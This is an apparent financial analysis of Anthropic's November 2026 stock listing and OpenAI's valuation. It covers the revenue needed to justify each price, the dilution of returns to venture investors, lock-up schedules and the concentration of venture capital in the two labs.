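Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. It ended the day at $1.28 trillion, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026). OpenAI's latest investors bought in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The revenue figures below come from applying Peterson's formula to these valuations, with the same starting revenue as before. More recent revenue would hardly change the figures, since doubling the starting revenue lowers the reference requirement by only 2% to 3%.

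| Company and price | 15% discount rate, 25% margin | 10% discount rate, 25% margin | 10% discount rate, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $1.96 trillion | $0.85 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| Anthropic at $1.28 trillion | $1.97 trillion | $0.85 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | $2.32 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $0.61 trillion |

Aswath Damodaran, a valuation specialist at New York University, worked in the other direction, forecasting Anthropic's revenue and then calculating a value. According to 金融界, he valued the company at $1.48 trillion, assuming revenue close to $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a cost of capital of 9.74%. That nearly matches the middle column for $1.5 trillion, but mostly because the two methods use similar assumptions, so each only weakly supports the other. Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue runs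 from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Damodaran points out that Anthropic's top five customers supply a quarter of its revenue, and that companies may cut spending on AI agents in bad times. Another risk is that the AI market matures slowly. In his August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he estimates that Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue to justify a $2 trillion valuation if the market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. At a 10% cost of capital, waiting five more years raises the required revenue by about 60%.

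Ludovic Phalippou, who writes about valuation in private markets, rejects this kind of calculation. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs "usually matter far more than the mathematics" and doubts that anyone can say what the AI industry will look like in five years. The first table of results supports the point about inputs. But a buyer at $1.28 trillion accepts some combination of revenue, margin and waiting time even if nobody calculates it, and the formula at least rules out some combinations.

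### When share classes differ

The calculation assumes that OpenAI is worth its full $852 billion valuation. Gornall and Strebulaev argued in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020) that such valuations usually overstate what a private company is worth. A post-money valuation applies the price of the newest preferred shares to every share, although older shares often have weaker rights.

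Suppose new investors pay $100 million for 10% of a company, so its headline valuation is $1 billion. The company is equally likely to sell for $1 billion or $100 million, and the new investors have a liquidation preference. They receive $100 million either way, so their stake is worth what they paid. The other shareholders receive $900 million or nothing, so their stake is worth $450 million on average. The whole company is therefore worth $550 million, little more than half its headline valuation.

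Gornall and Strebulaev valued each class of share at 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and found that those valuations were 48% too high on average. The size of the error at OpenAI is unknown because outsiders don't have all the terms of its preferred shares. If the business were worth three quarters of the $852 billion, the reference case would need $982 billion of revenue in year ten instead of $1.32 trillion. This correction does not apply to Anthropic's listed shares, because buyers paid the market price for shares without a preference.

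### PitchBook's test for 2030

In *Anthropic*, an analysis for PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calculated that the company would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow by 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation, assuming a 12% discount rate and 3% growth after that year. If 30% to 35% of revenue became free cash flow, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue.

| Scenario | Gross margin | 2030 revenue | 2030 free cash flow | Value in June 2026 |
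|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed for $965 billion | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $120–135 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1,150–1,650 billion |

These revenues come much sooner than Peterson's, mainly because Rolfes assumes that fast growth ends in 2030. On Peterson's reference path, Anthropic's revenue is only about $186 billion in the fourth year but keeps growing 41% a year until the tenth. Rolfes calls the early cut-off conservative, which is fair for a company that may still be growing quickly then.

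Rolfes estimated gross margin by subtracting all computing costs from revenue, so the 85% margin in Anthropic's accounts can't be compared with the table. By this measure, Anthropic's margins in the second and third quarters of 2026 were high enough for the $965 billion case. But its first-day value of $1.28 trillion is in the bull range, which requires a margin of at least 55%, and its highest quarterly margin was only 52%.

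The assumed cash margin is also optimistic, given the gross margin. If gross margin is 40% to 50% and the cash margin is 30% to 35%, at most 20 cents of each dollar of revenue remain for salaries, sales, taxes and equipment. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs other than computing were 49 cents per dollar of revenue, or about 36 cents without share-based pay. Those costs should shrink relative to revenue as the company grows, but they would have to shrink a lot to allow that cash margin.

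Growth has been the stronger part of the case for these prices. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, August 2026) found that both labs were growing about as fast as any company of their size in history, or faster. Anthropic reportedly expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. From there, it could reach the revenue needed to justify a $965 billion valuation by growing 33% to 52% a year.

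Anthropic has also beaten professional investors' forecasts. *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026) reports figures from a January presentation by the investment firm Coatue. Coatue expected Anthropic to have $18 billion of revenue in 2026, but it had $33 billion in the first nine months. If Anthropic reached Coatue's 2030 valuation, an investor who bought at February's $380 billion valuation would have about five times their money before dilution. The investor could sell then instead of waiting for the cash Anthropic generates in the 2040s, provided a buyer was willing to pay for that future cash.

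### Cahn's $600 billion question

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, made a similar calculation for the whole industry in the June 2024 essay *AI's $600B Question*. Cahn took Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were heading for about $150 billion a year, and doubled them to cover the buildings, power and other equipment around the chips. Cahn then doubled the result to allow the companies that use the computing a 50% gross margin. The industry therefore needed $600 billion of revenue to pay for one year's chips. Cahn could find only about $100 billion, even with generous guesses for the large technology companies, and put OpenAI's revenue at $3.4 billion.

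Nvidia's total sales now run at roughly $470 billion a year, so Cahn's method puts the annual revenue needed at almost $1.9 trillion, about three times his 2024 figure. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $118 billion this autumn, or about 6% of the amount needed. In 2024, OpenAI alone had about 0.6%. Revenue has grown much faster than spending on chips, but the shortfall in dollars is probably wider than when Cahn wrote.

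The comparison makes the shortfall look too large, because chips bought this year can earn money for several years and other companies also earn revenue from them. Peterson cites a Gartner forecast of $1.04 trillion for worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2026, though the forecast may count some sales between businesses more than once. Cahn was right that the industry needed far more revenue, but anyone who concluded in 2024 that it would not come, and sold, missed a very large rise in the labs' value.

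### How far selling access can go

Subscriptions could supply only a small part of the revenue OpenAI needs. In February 2026 it had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. If those numbers grew to 200 million and 100 million, subscriptions would bring in about $53 billion a year at roughly today's prices. The other $1.27 trillion in the reference case would have to come from customers who pay by the token.

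More use doesn't always bring in much more money, either. OpenAI's tokens on Vercel's gateway almost doubled between June and July 2026, but their value at list prices rose by only about 15%. Computing capacity also limits revenue. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year from 1.9 gigawatts. At that rate, revenue of $1.32 trillion would take 125 gigawatts, so revenue per gigawatt will have to be much higher than it is now.

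If individuals and businesses spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need 56% of it to justify their spring valuations in the reference case. At November's prices of $1.25 trillion and $1.28 trillion, they would need 79%. With a 10% discount rate and a 25% margin, the share needed at November's prices falls to 34%. Two leading companies could win that share, but application companies, cloud companies and Google would also compete for the same spending.

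### Income beyond selling access

Both labs are looking for other income, and advertising has the clearest results so far. OpenAI said in March that an advertising trial had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. If that revenue grew a thousandfold and OpenAI kept 40% of it as cash, advertising would supply $40 billion a year, or 12% of the $330 billion in the reference case.

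Many large customers need help before they can use AI agents. OpenAI set up a majority-owned company in May to install its systems and redesign customers' work around them. Anthropic is spending $100 million to train 10,000 engineers for similar work, and reportedly holds a minority stake in a separate services company. This work needs many people. Accenture produced $10.9 billion of free cash flow on $69.7 billion of revenue, so a business of its size would cover about 3% of what OpenAI needs. OpenAI also reportedly promised outside investors in its installation company a return of at least 17.5%, which leaves less for its own shareholders. The main benefit may be that customers buy more tokens afterwards.

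There is much less evidence for payment by result. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed it in January for scientific work, along with licences on discoveries, but OpenAI has reported no revenue from either. Under payment by result, OpenAI would also have to bear the cost of failed attempts.

Drug royalties are a more distant source of revenue. OpenAI used GPT-5 to propose experiments, which Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, ran in its automated laboratory. This cut the cost of making one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has said whether OpenAI gets a share. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up with no publicly known drug candidate. Even a very successful drug would add little. A 5% royalty on $5 billion of yearly sales is $250 million, and OpenAI would need more than 1,300 such drugs to reach $330 billion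 a year. A lab that owned the drugs would earn more from each success, but it would have to pay for trials, most of which fail.

OpenAI also has a stake of undisclosed size in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT-services firms and plans to use AI in them. A minority owner receives only its share of profits or of a sale, so the firms' revenue does not count as OpenAI's. A company that depends heavily on AI may also decide not to share the gains with an AI lab. For example, the robot maker Figure stopped using OpenAI's models in 2025 and built its own because it needed models designed around its robots.

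The most ambitious hope is AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher a company goal, and Mowshowitz considers such self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan. Rolfes reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic puts into use, and that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. These figures suggest that the tools save a lot of work, though code volume is a poor measure of research progress. Faster research would not bring in money directly, but it could raise profit by cutting the cost of each new model or by keeping a lab ahead for longer, unless rivals speed up just as much and pass the savings on to customers.

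On present evidence, none of these sources comes close to filling the gap. Advertising and installation already bring in money, but not much. The others matter mainly to investors who think AI could become much more capable within a few years.

### A small chance of an enormous outcome

An investor can buy at a $1 trillion valuation even if they reject every forecast that reaches that value. The following hypothetical example uses today's money throughout.

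| What happens to the lab | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals overtake it | 50% | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| It becomes a large, profitable company | 47% | $500 billion | $235 billion |
| Its AI does a large part of the world's work | 3% | $25 trillion | $750 billion |
| Average | | | $1,035 billion |

The lab has a 97% chance of being worth less than half its price. Its expected value is still above $1 trillion, but nearly three quarters of that comes from the least likely outcome. Venture funds routinely make this kind of bet, but a fund that puts most of its money into one such lab will probably lose much of it, even if these odds are correct.

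Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American economy. A market that size would be large enough for the third row. In Peterson's easiest case, a $25 trillion lab would need about $10 trillion of yearly revenue, or about a third of that market. Damodaran is sceptical of such totals and called a similar $22 trillion estimate for xAI "more hallucination than estimate".

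The argument is hard to refute because almost any result fits it. If the lab's sales fall next year, a believer can answer that failure was always more likely than the great success. Investors can't work out the 3% from the lab's accounts, or from past cases, since no company has ever done a large part of the world's work. Yet the price depends heavily on it. The lab is worth $537 billion if the chance is 1% and the other 2% goes to the first row, and $1.28 trillion if the chance is 4%.

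The $25 trillion is easier to question than the 3% because it assumes that shareholders would keep the profits of a company that had replaced much of the world's paid work. Damodaran points out in his slides that the largest markets for AI come with the largest job losses, and he expects pressure for higher taxes and for rules that protect jobs. Strong rivals would also force prices down, which would pass much of the gain to customers. If shareholders kept only a quarter of the $25 trillion, the average would fall to about $470 billion.

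Several labs also can't each collect a third of the same market in the same future, so the 3% must be the chance that this lab wins, which is smaller than the chance that AI transforms the economy. An investor who relies on the argument should decide in advance which results would reduce the 3% to 1%, since that change alone would cut the price almost in half.

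## What Anthropic's listing returned to venture funds

The venture funds that made the most from Anthropic bought shares when investors valued the company at between $4 billion and $61.5 billion. They did not need it to become worth $25 trillion to earn those returns. Its listing in November 2026 gave their shares a public market price.

### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's record of $75 billion. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic. That total excludes the suppliers' $26 billion purchase.

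On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The gain to buyers at $83 came partly at the expense of earlier shareholders, since Anthropic could apparently have charged more. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, reports that Jay Ritter, an expert on listings, estimated the forgone money at about $20 billion. The public offering accounts for only $16 billion of this, so Ritter probably also counted the suppliers' shares. The cost to a venture fund was small, because at $97.17 Anthropic could have raised the same sum by issuing about 1% less of the company.

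The first-day rise is also weak evidence of demand for AI. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, pointed out that American listings typically rise by about that much (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

The shares fell to $88.91 the next day, at the end of a week in which the Nasdaq lost 10%. On 24 November they dropped as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). One analyst called this "the real price discovery", while three brokers stayed positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). By 4 December the price had recovered to $91.88, after rising 11% that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*). The returns below use the $83 IPO price unless stated otherwise.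 They would be 9% smaller at the lowest price and 11% larger at the 4 December price.

### Why one share price gives two valuations

Before the listing, news reports valued Anthropic at either $1.02 trillion or $1.4 trillion, both at $78 a share. The lower figure, from the Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), is based only on the 13.09 billion shares that would exist after the listing. The higher figure is fully diluted, meaning it also includes shares Anthropic may have to issue later, for a total of about 18.1 billion. These additional shares include employees' options and unvested shares, Amazon's remaining convertible notes, and shares promised to match employees' donations.

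At the final price of $83, Cape Fear Advisors calculates a valuation of $1.10 trillion using the smaller share count and $1.51 trillion using the larger one. The larger count makes the valuation 37% higher, a much bigger effect than the difference between $78 and $83 a share.

Comparing a fully diluted valuation with one that isn't can make a fall look much larger than it was. Cameron writes that Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day but had "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close", a fall of more than a third. But the shares closed 13% below their opening price. The first figure is probably fully diluted and the second is not.

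The fully diluted figure is the right one for calculating a return from a private round, because the round's post-money valuation normally includes options and other promised shares too.

### The $61.5 billion round

In March 2025 the venture firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round in Anthropic at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion. At a valuation of $1.51 trillion, the round's investors would have made about 24.5 times their money if Anthropic had issued no more shares. They made about 15 times instead, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article.

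The next table shows most of the reason. The $105 billion for the listing includes the suppliers' purchase but not the banks' extra shares.

| Round | New money | Post-money valuation | Share of company sold | Value of $1 at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | about $15 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | up to $6.60 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | up to $3.40 |
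| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | up to $1.45 |
| Listing, November 2026 | $105 billion | $1.51 trillion | 7.0% | $1 |

For the March 2025 investors, the return formula gives:

**24.5 × (1 − 0.071) × (1 − 0.079) × (1 − 0.067) × (1 − 0.070) = 18.2**

Four of the largest fundraisings in history reduced these investors' percentage stake by only about a quarter, because Anthropic's price rose so quickly. The further drop from 18.2% to 15% requires another 18% of dilution, probably mostly from shares for employees. Cameron counts about 2.9 billion employee options and other awards, or 16% of fully diluted shares, though Anthropic granted some of them before March 2025. The "up to" figures in the table leave out dilution from employee shares, so the true returns are somewhat lower.

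### Returns by date of entry

At least four venture firms stood to make at least ten times their money, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. They are probably Menlo Ventures, Spark Capital, Factorial Funds and Sound Ventures, the four named in 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026).

| Investor | Entry | Paid | Stake at listing | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
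| Menlo Ventures | Several rounds | About $1.2 billion (estimate) | $25 billion | about 21 |
| Sound Ventures | Not published | $435 million | $7 billion | 16 |
| Notable Capital | $61.5 billion valuation | About 10% of the US part of a fund | Not published | about 15 |
| Iconiq | From 2025 | More than $6 billion | More than $26 billion | about 4 |
| GIC, a Singapore sovereign fund | $183 billion, $380 billion and $965 billion | More than $4.5 billion | About 1% of Anthropic | about 2.4 to 3.3 |

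Menlo's multiple is slightly higher, at $83 per dollar invested, because it is based on the expected valuation of $1.4 trillion. Menlo's and Lightspeed's stakes are worth about $25 billion each, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). If Lightspeed bought nothing before the round it led, it can't have made much more than 15 times its money, so its stake must have cost at least $1.7 billion.

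GIC's range again depends on which shares are counted. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) says GIC and the Scottish investment firm Baillie Gifford made 15 times their money, the same as Notable. GIC could not have made that much, because it first bought at a $183 billion valuation and would have made only about eight times its money even without dilution.

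Spark invested earliest among the firms whose entry is known, leading a round of about $450 million in May 2023 that valued Anthropic at about $4 billion. Spark's total return is not public, but the return on that first investment can be estimated. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists the round's price as $11.23 a share. Later investors' returns imply that Anthropic has since split each share into about ten, so the 2023 price is equivalent to $1.12 now, and $83 is 74 times that. Over the same period, the company's total value rose about 375-fold. These figures suggest that dilution reduced the 2023 investors' percentage stake by roughly four fifths, but that they still earned a higher return than anyone who invested later.

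FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had invested $500 million earlier that year at the same price of $11.23 a share. In 2024 the managers of its bankruptcy sold the shares for about $30 each, 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and raised $1.3 billion. If the tenfold split is right, the same shares were worth about $37 billion at the listing price. The sale was reasonable, because the managers had to repay FTX's customers and could hardly risk their money by waiting. But it shows how much of Spark's return came from being able to hold its shares.

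Investors who did wait took a real risk. According to Dina, investors at Bessemer Venture Partners wrote in an April 2024 memo that the firm could lose some or all of its investment if Anthropic fell short of its goals. Bessemer's stake was worth about $10 billion at the listing.

Notable's investment is the easiest to compare with ordinary venture investing. A stake that starts as 10% of a fund's money and grows 15 times returns one and a half times the fund, before fees. That is an excellent result, but to triple the fund, the other 90% still has to return about 1.7 times its cost.

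### Paper gains and cash

Limited partners care most about DPI (distributions to paid-in capital), the cash a fund has paid back for each dollar they put in. Anthropic's listing has so far done little to raise it.

Venture funds seem to have sold nothing in the offering. The seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares each, which accounts for all 23.6 million shares sold by existing shareholders, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic had worked on a broader plan for shareholder sales, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Before fees, 98% of the money from the offering went to Anthropic itself, though David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, called the listing a "cashout for Wall Street".

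Lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including many that Anthropic has not yet issued. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the release dates.

| Date | Shares released, at most |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million, held by employees and by directors other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
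| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares will be released over the next year, in batches about two weeks apart after each set of results. Employees could sell immediately, but 15 December appears to be the earliest date venture funds can sell. The staged release should prevent a sudden jump in supply, though MarketWatch expects the growing number of shares to put downward pressure on the price. The 1.7 billion shares due after the annual results were worth $156 billion at the 4 December price, more than Anthropic raised in the listing.

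A large holder also has to sell slowly to avoid pushing down the price. Menlo and Lightspeed each own about 300 million shares, more than a third of the first day's trading volume. MiniMax's early backers fared worse while they waited to sell, because its shares had lost most of their gain before the lock-up ended.

Suppose a fund's $100 million investment is worth $1.5 billion on paper. If the fund sells at that price, the venture firm keeps 20% of the $1.4 billion profit as carried interest, and the limited partners receive $1.22 billion, or 12.2 times the investment. If the share price halves before the sale, they receive $620 million, or 6.2 times. The fund can also distribute the shares to its limited partners, who then decide when to sell. The fund records the return at the share price on the day of the distribution, even if the price falls the next week.

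Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo, told CNBC that the firm had delivered returns of more than $1 billion to each of more than five investors. If he was counting the $25 billion stake, most of those returns were still on paper, though Menlo may have sold some shares privately before the listing.

Some investors don't want to sell even when they can. GIC intends to remain a shareholder after the IPO, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). A sovereign fund can hold shares indefinitely, whereas a venture fund usually has to close after about ten years. Funds that bought Anthropic shares between 2023 and 2025 still have time to hold them, and their partners earn more carried interest if the shares keep rising.

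The case for holding the shares is weaker from a limited partner's point of view. An endowment can now buy Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq without giving a venture firm a fifth of the profit. It may also need the cash for other commitments, including those to new venture funds. A firm that keeps the shares should be able to explain why it can judge a listed company better than the endowment can.

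### How funds changed their habits to take part

*Anthropic is now AI's bellwether* (Garfinkle, 2026) also reported that Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, but that no venture firm owns more than 5% of it. A firm that wanted the traditional 10% stake in March 2025 would have needed $6.15 billion. Most firms accepted much smaller stakes, and many still needed more money than one ordinary fund could supply.

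One way for a venture firm to invest more than its fund could supply was to raise a special-purpose vehicle for a single investment, as Thrive did for OpenAI. Press reports in 2024 described Menlo doing the same for Anthropic. The $435 million Sound invested was much more than the roughly $240 million it had raised for its AI fund in 2023, so a good part of the money must have come from elsewhere.

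These vehicles charge their own fees. Suppose one takes 4% at the start and 20% of any profit. An investor who joined Anthropic's March 2025 round through it would have made about 11.7 times their money instead of 15. The fees matter more to someone who bought in May 2026, whose smaller gain of 45% would fall to 31%, or to 21% if the vehicle had bought its stake through a second one with the same fees. A vehicle that holds a single company also has no other investments to make up for a loss.

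Firms raised larger funds too. Lightspeed announced more than $9 billion of new funds in December 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz followed with about $15 billion the next month. If a good return means tripling the money, Lightspeed would have to turn $9 billion into $27 billion, slightly more than its entire Anthropic stake was worth at listing. The new funds also have to invest at today's prices.

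Notable normally backs much younger companies. The $61.5 billion valuation was by far the highest it had paid in 25 years, and several of its limited partners were hesitant. Their doubts were sensible, since Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks earlier. Limited partners who choose an early-stage firm also usually have another manager for late-stage investments, and may not want the early-stage firm to make those too.

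Some firms hold the same company in several of their funds, which can create conflicts between the funds' investors. If a firm's 2023 fund owns Anthropic and its 2026 fund buys more at a high price, the purchase supports the value of the older fund's stake, but the newer fund's limited partners pay for it. The two groups may also want to sell at different times. Other firms now back direct competitors, which venture firms traditionally avoided. Sequoia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. That reduces the harm from picking the wrong lab, though a fall in demand for AI would hurt all three.

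### Where venture money went in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60% of the venture capital invested in American companies in the first half of 2026. Rounds of $100 million or more, including theirs, made up 87.5% of that capital, while the number of deals fell.

The two labs announced about $217 billion of rounds in those six months. If that was 60% of the American total, the total was about $360 billion, and rounds below $100 million added up to roughly $45 billion. These figures are estimates, because some of OpenAI's money depends on conditions and may not arrive. But $45 billion in half a year is a lot of money for smaller companies, and we can't tell from their share alone whether they got less than before. The falling number of deals is better evidence that fewer of them found investors. High interest rates and several years with few exits may also have contributed to the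 decline.

Nearly all the third-quarter rounds in Jinqiu's count were for companies other than model developers, so ordinary venture investing continued at the larger firms. The count is weaker evidence about small venture firms, which may suffer most if limited partners prefer managers who can invest in the leading labs.

The concentration figures will probably improve in 2027 even if nothing changes for other start-ups. Anthropic now raises money on the stock market, so its fundraising will no longer count as venture capital, and OpenAI plans to go public too.

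### A few winners, or too much in two companies

Many venture investors see nothing unusual in this, because a few companies have always produced most of the industry's profit and AI companies can become far larger than software companies did. Venture firms hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic shares, according to 金融界. When the firms sell, their limited partners will have cash for new funds, and some of it will reach young companies. Somesh Dash, a partner at the venture firm IVP, told CNBC he hopes at least six more AI companies will list at valuations above $10 billion in late 2027.

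This argument is incomplete because the few companies that produced most of the returns in the past used little of the money. Zoom, for example, had only $160 million of preferred shares on its books before it listed. Now the expected winners also take most of the money, at prices that leave less room to grow. Of the $111.5 billion Anthropic raised in the four private rounds in the table, 58% was invested at the $965 billion valuation and gained at most 45%. The average dollar in those rounds roughly tripled, while the money invested first grew to 15 times its original value. Tripling in under two years is still a very good return, but Anthropic is the best case so far.

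The concentration also changes the risk for funds that already own a winner. Suppose a fund put 10% of its money into Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and its other investments are still worth what they cost. Anthropic now makes up 63% of the fund's value, so if the shares halved, the fund would lose almost a third of its value. An endowment that backs several such funds owns Anthropic through each of them. It probably also owns Amazon, Google and Nvidia shares, whose value depends partly on the same demand for AI. The endowment ends up with far more in one company than it chose, even if each fund kept within its own limit when it bought.

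The first reading describes the early investors well, who took a risk on a company that might have failed and got a return to match. The second is closer to the truth for the money invested in 2026. Whether other start-ups have suffered is harder to say without knowing how many good companies failed to raise money.

Anthropic's success is also weak evidence of how the average AI investment performs. Firms with large gains have good reason to publicize them, while those that invested in weaker labs usually keep quiet. Investors in Inflection and Adept got back little more than they had put in, and most of OpenAI's investors still have only paper gains.

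Suppose a fund invested equal amounts in Anthropic and four other labs, and the other four only returned their cost. Before fees, the fund would have made 3.8 times its money if it bought Anthropic at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and 1.09 times if it bought at $965 billion. A limited partner choosing a new fund should therefore ask what the firm's last fund would have returned without its best company, and how much of its actual return it has paid out in cash.
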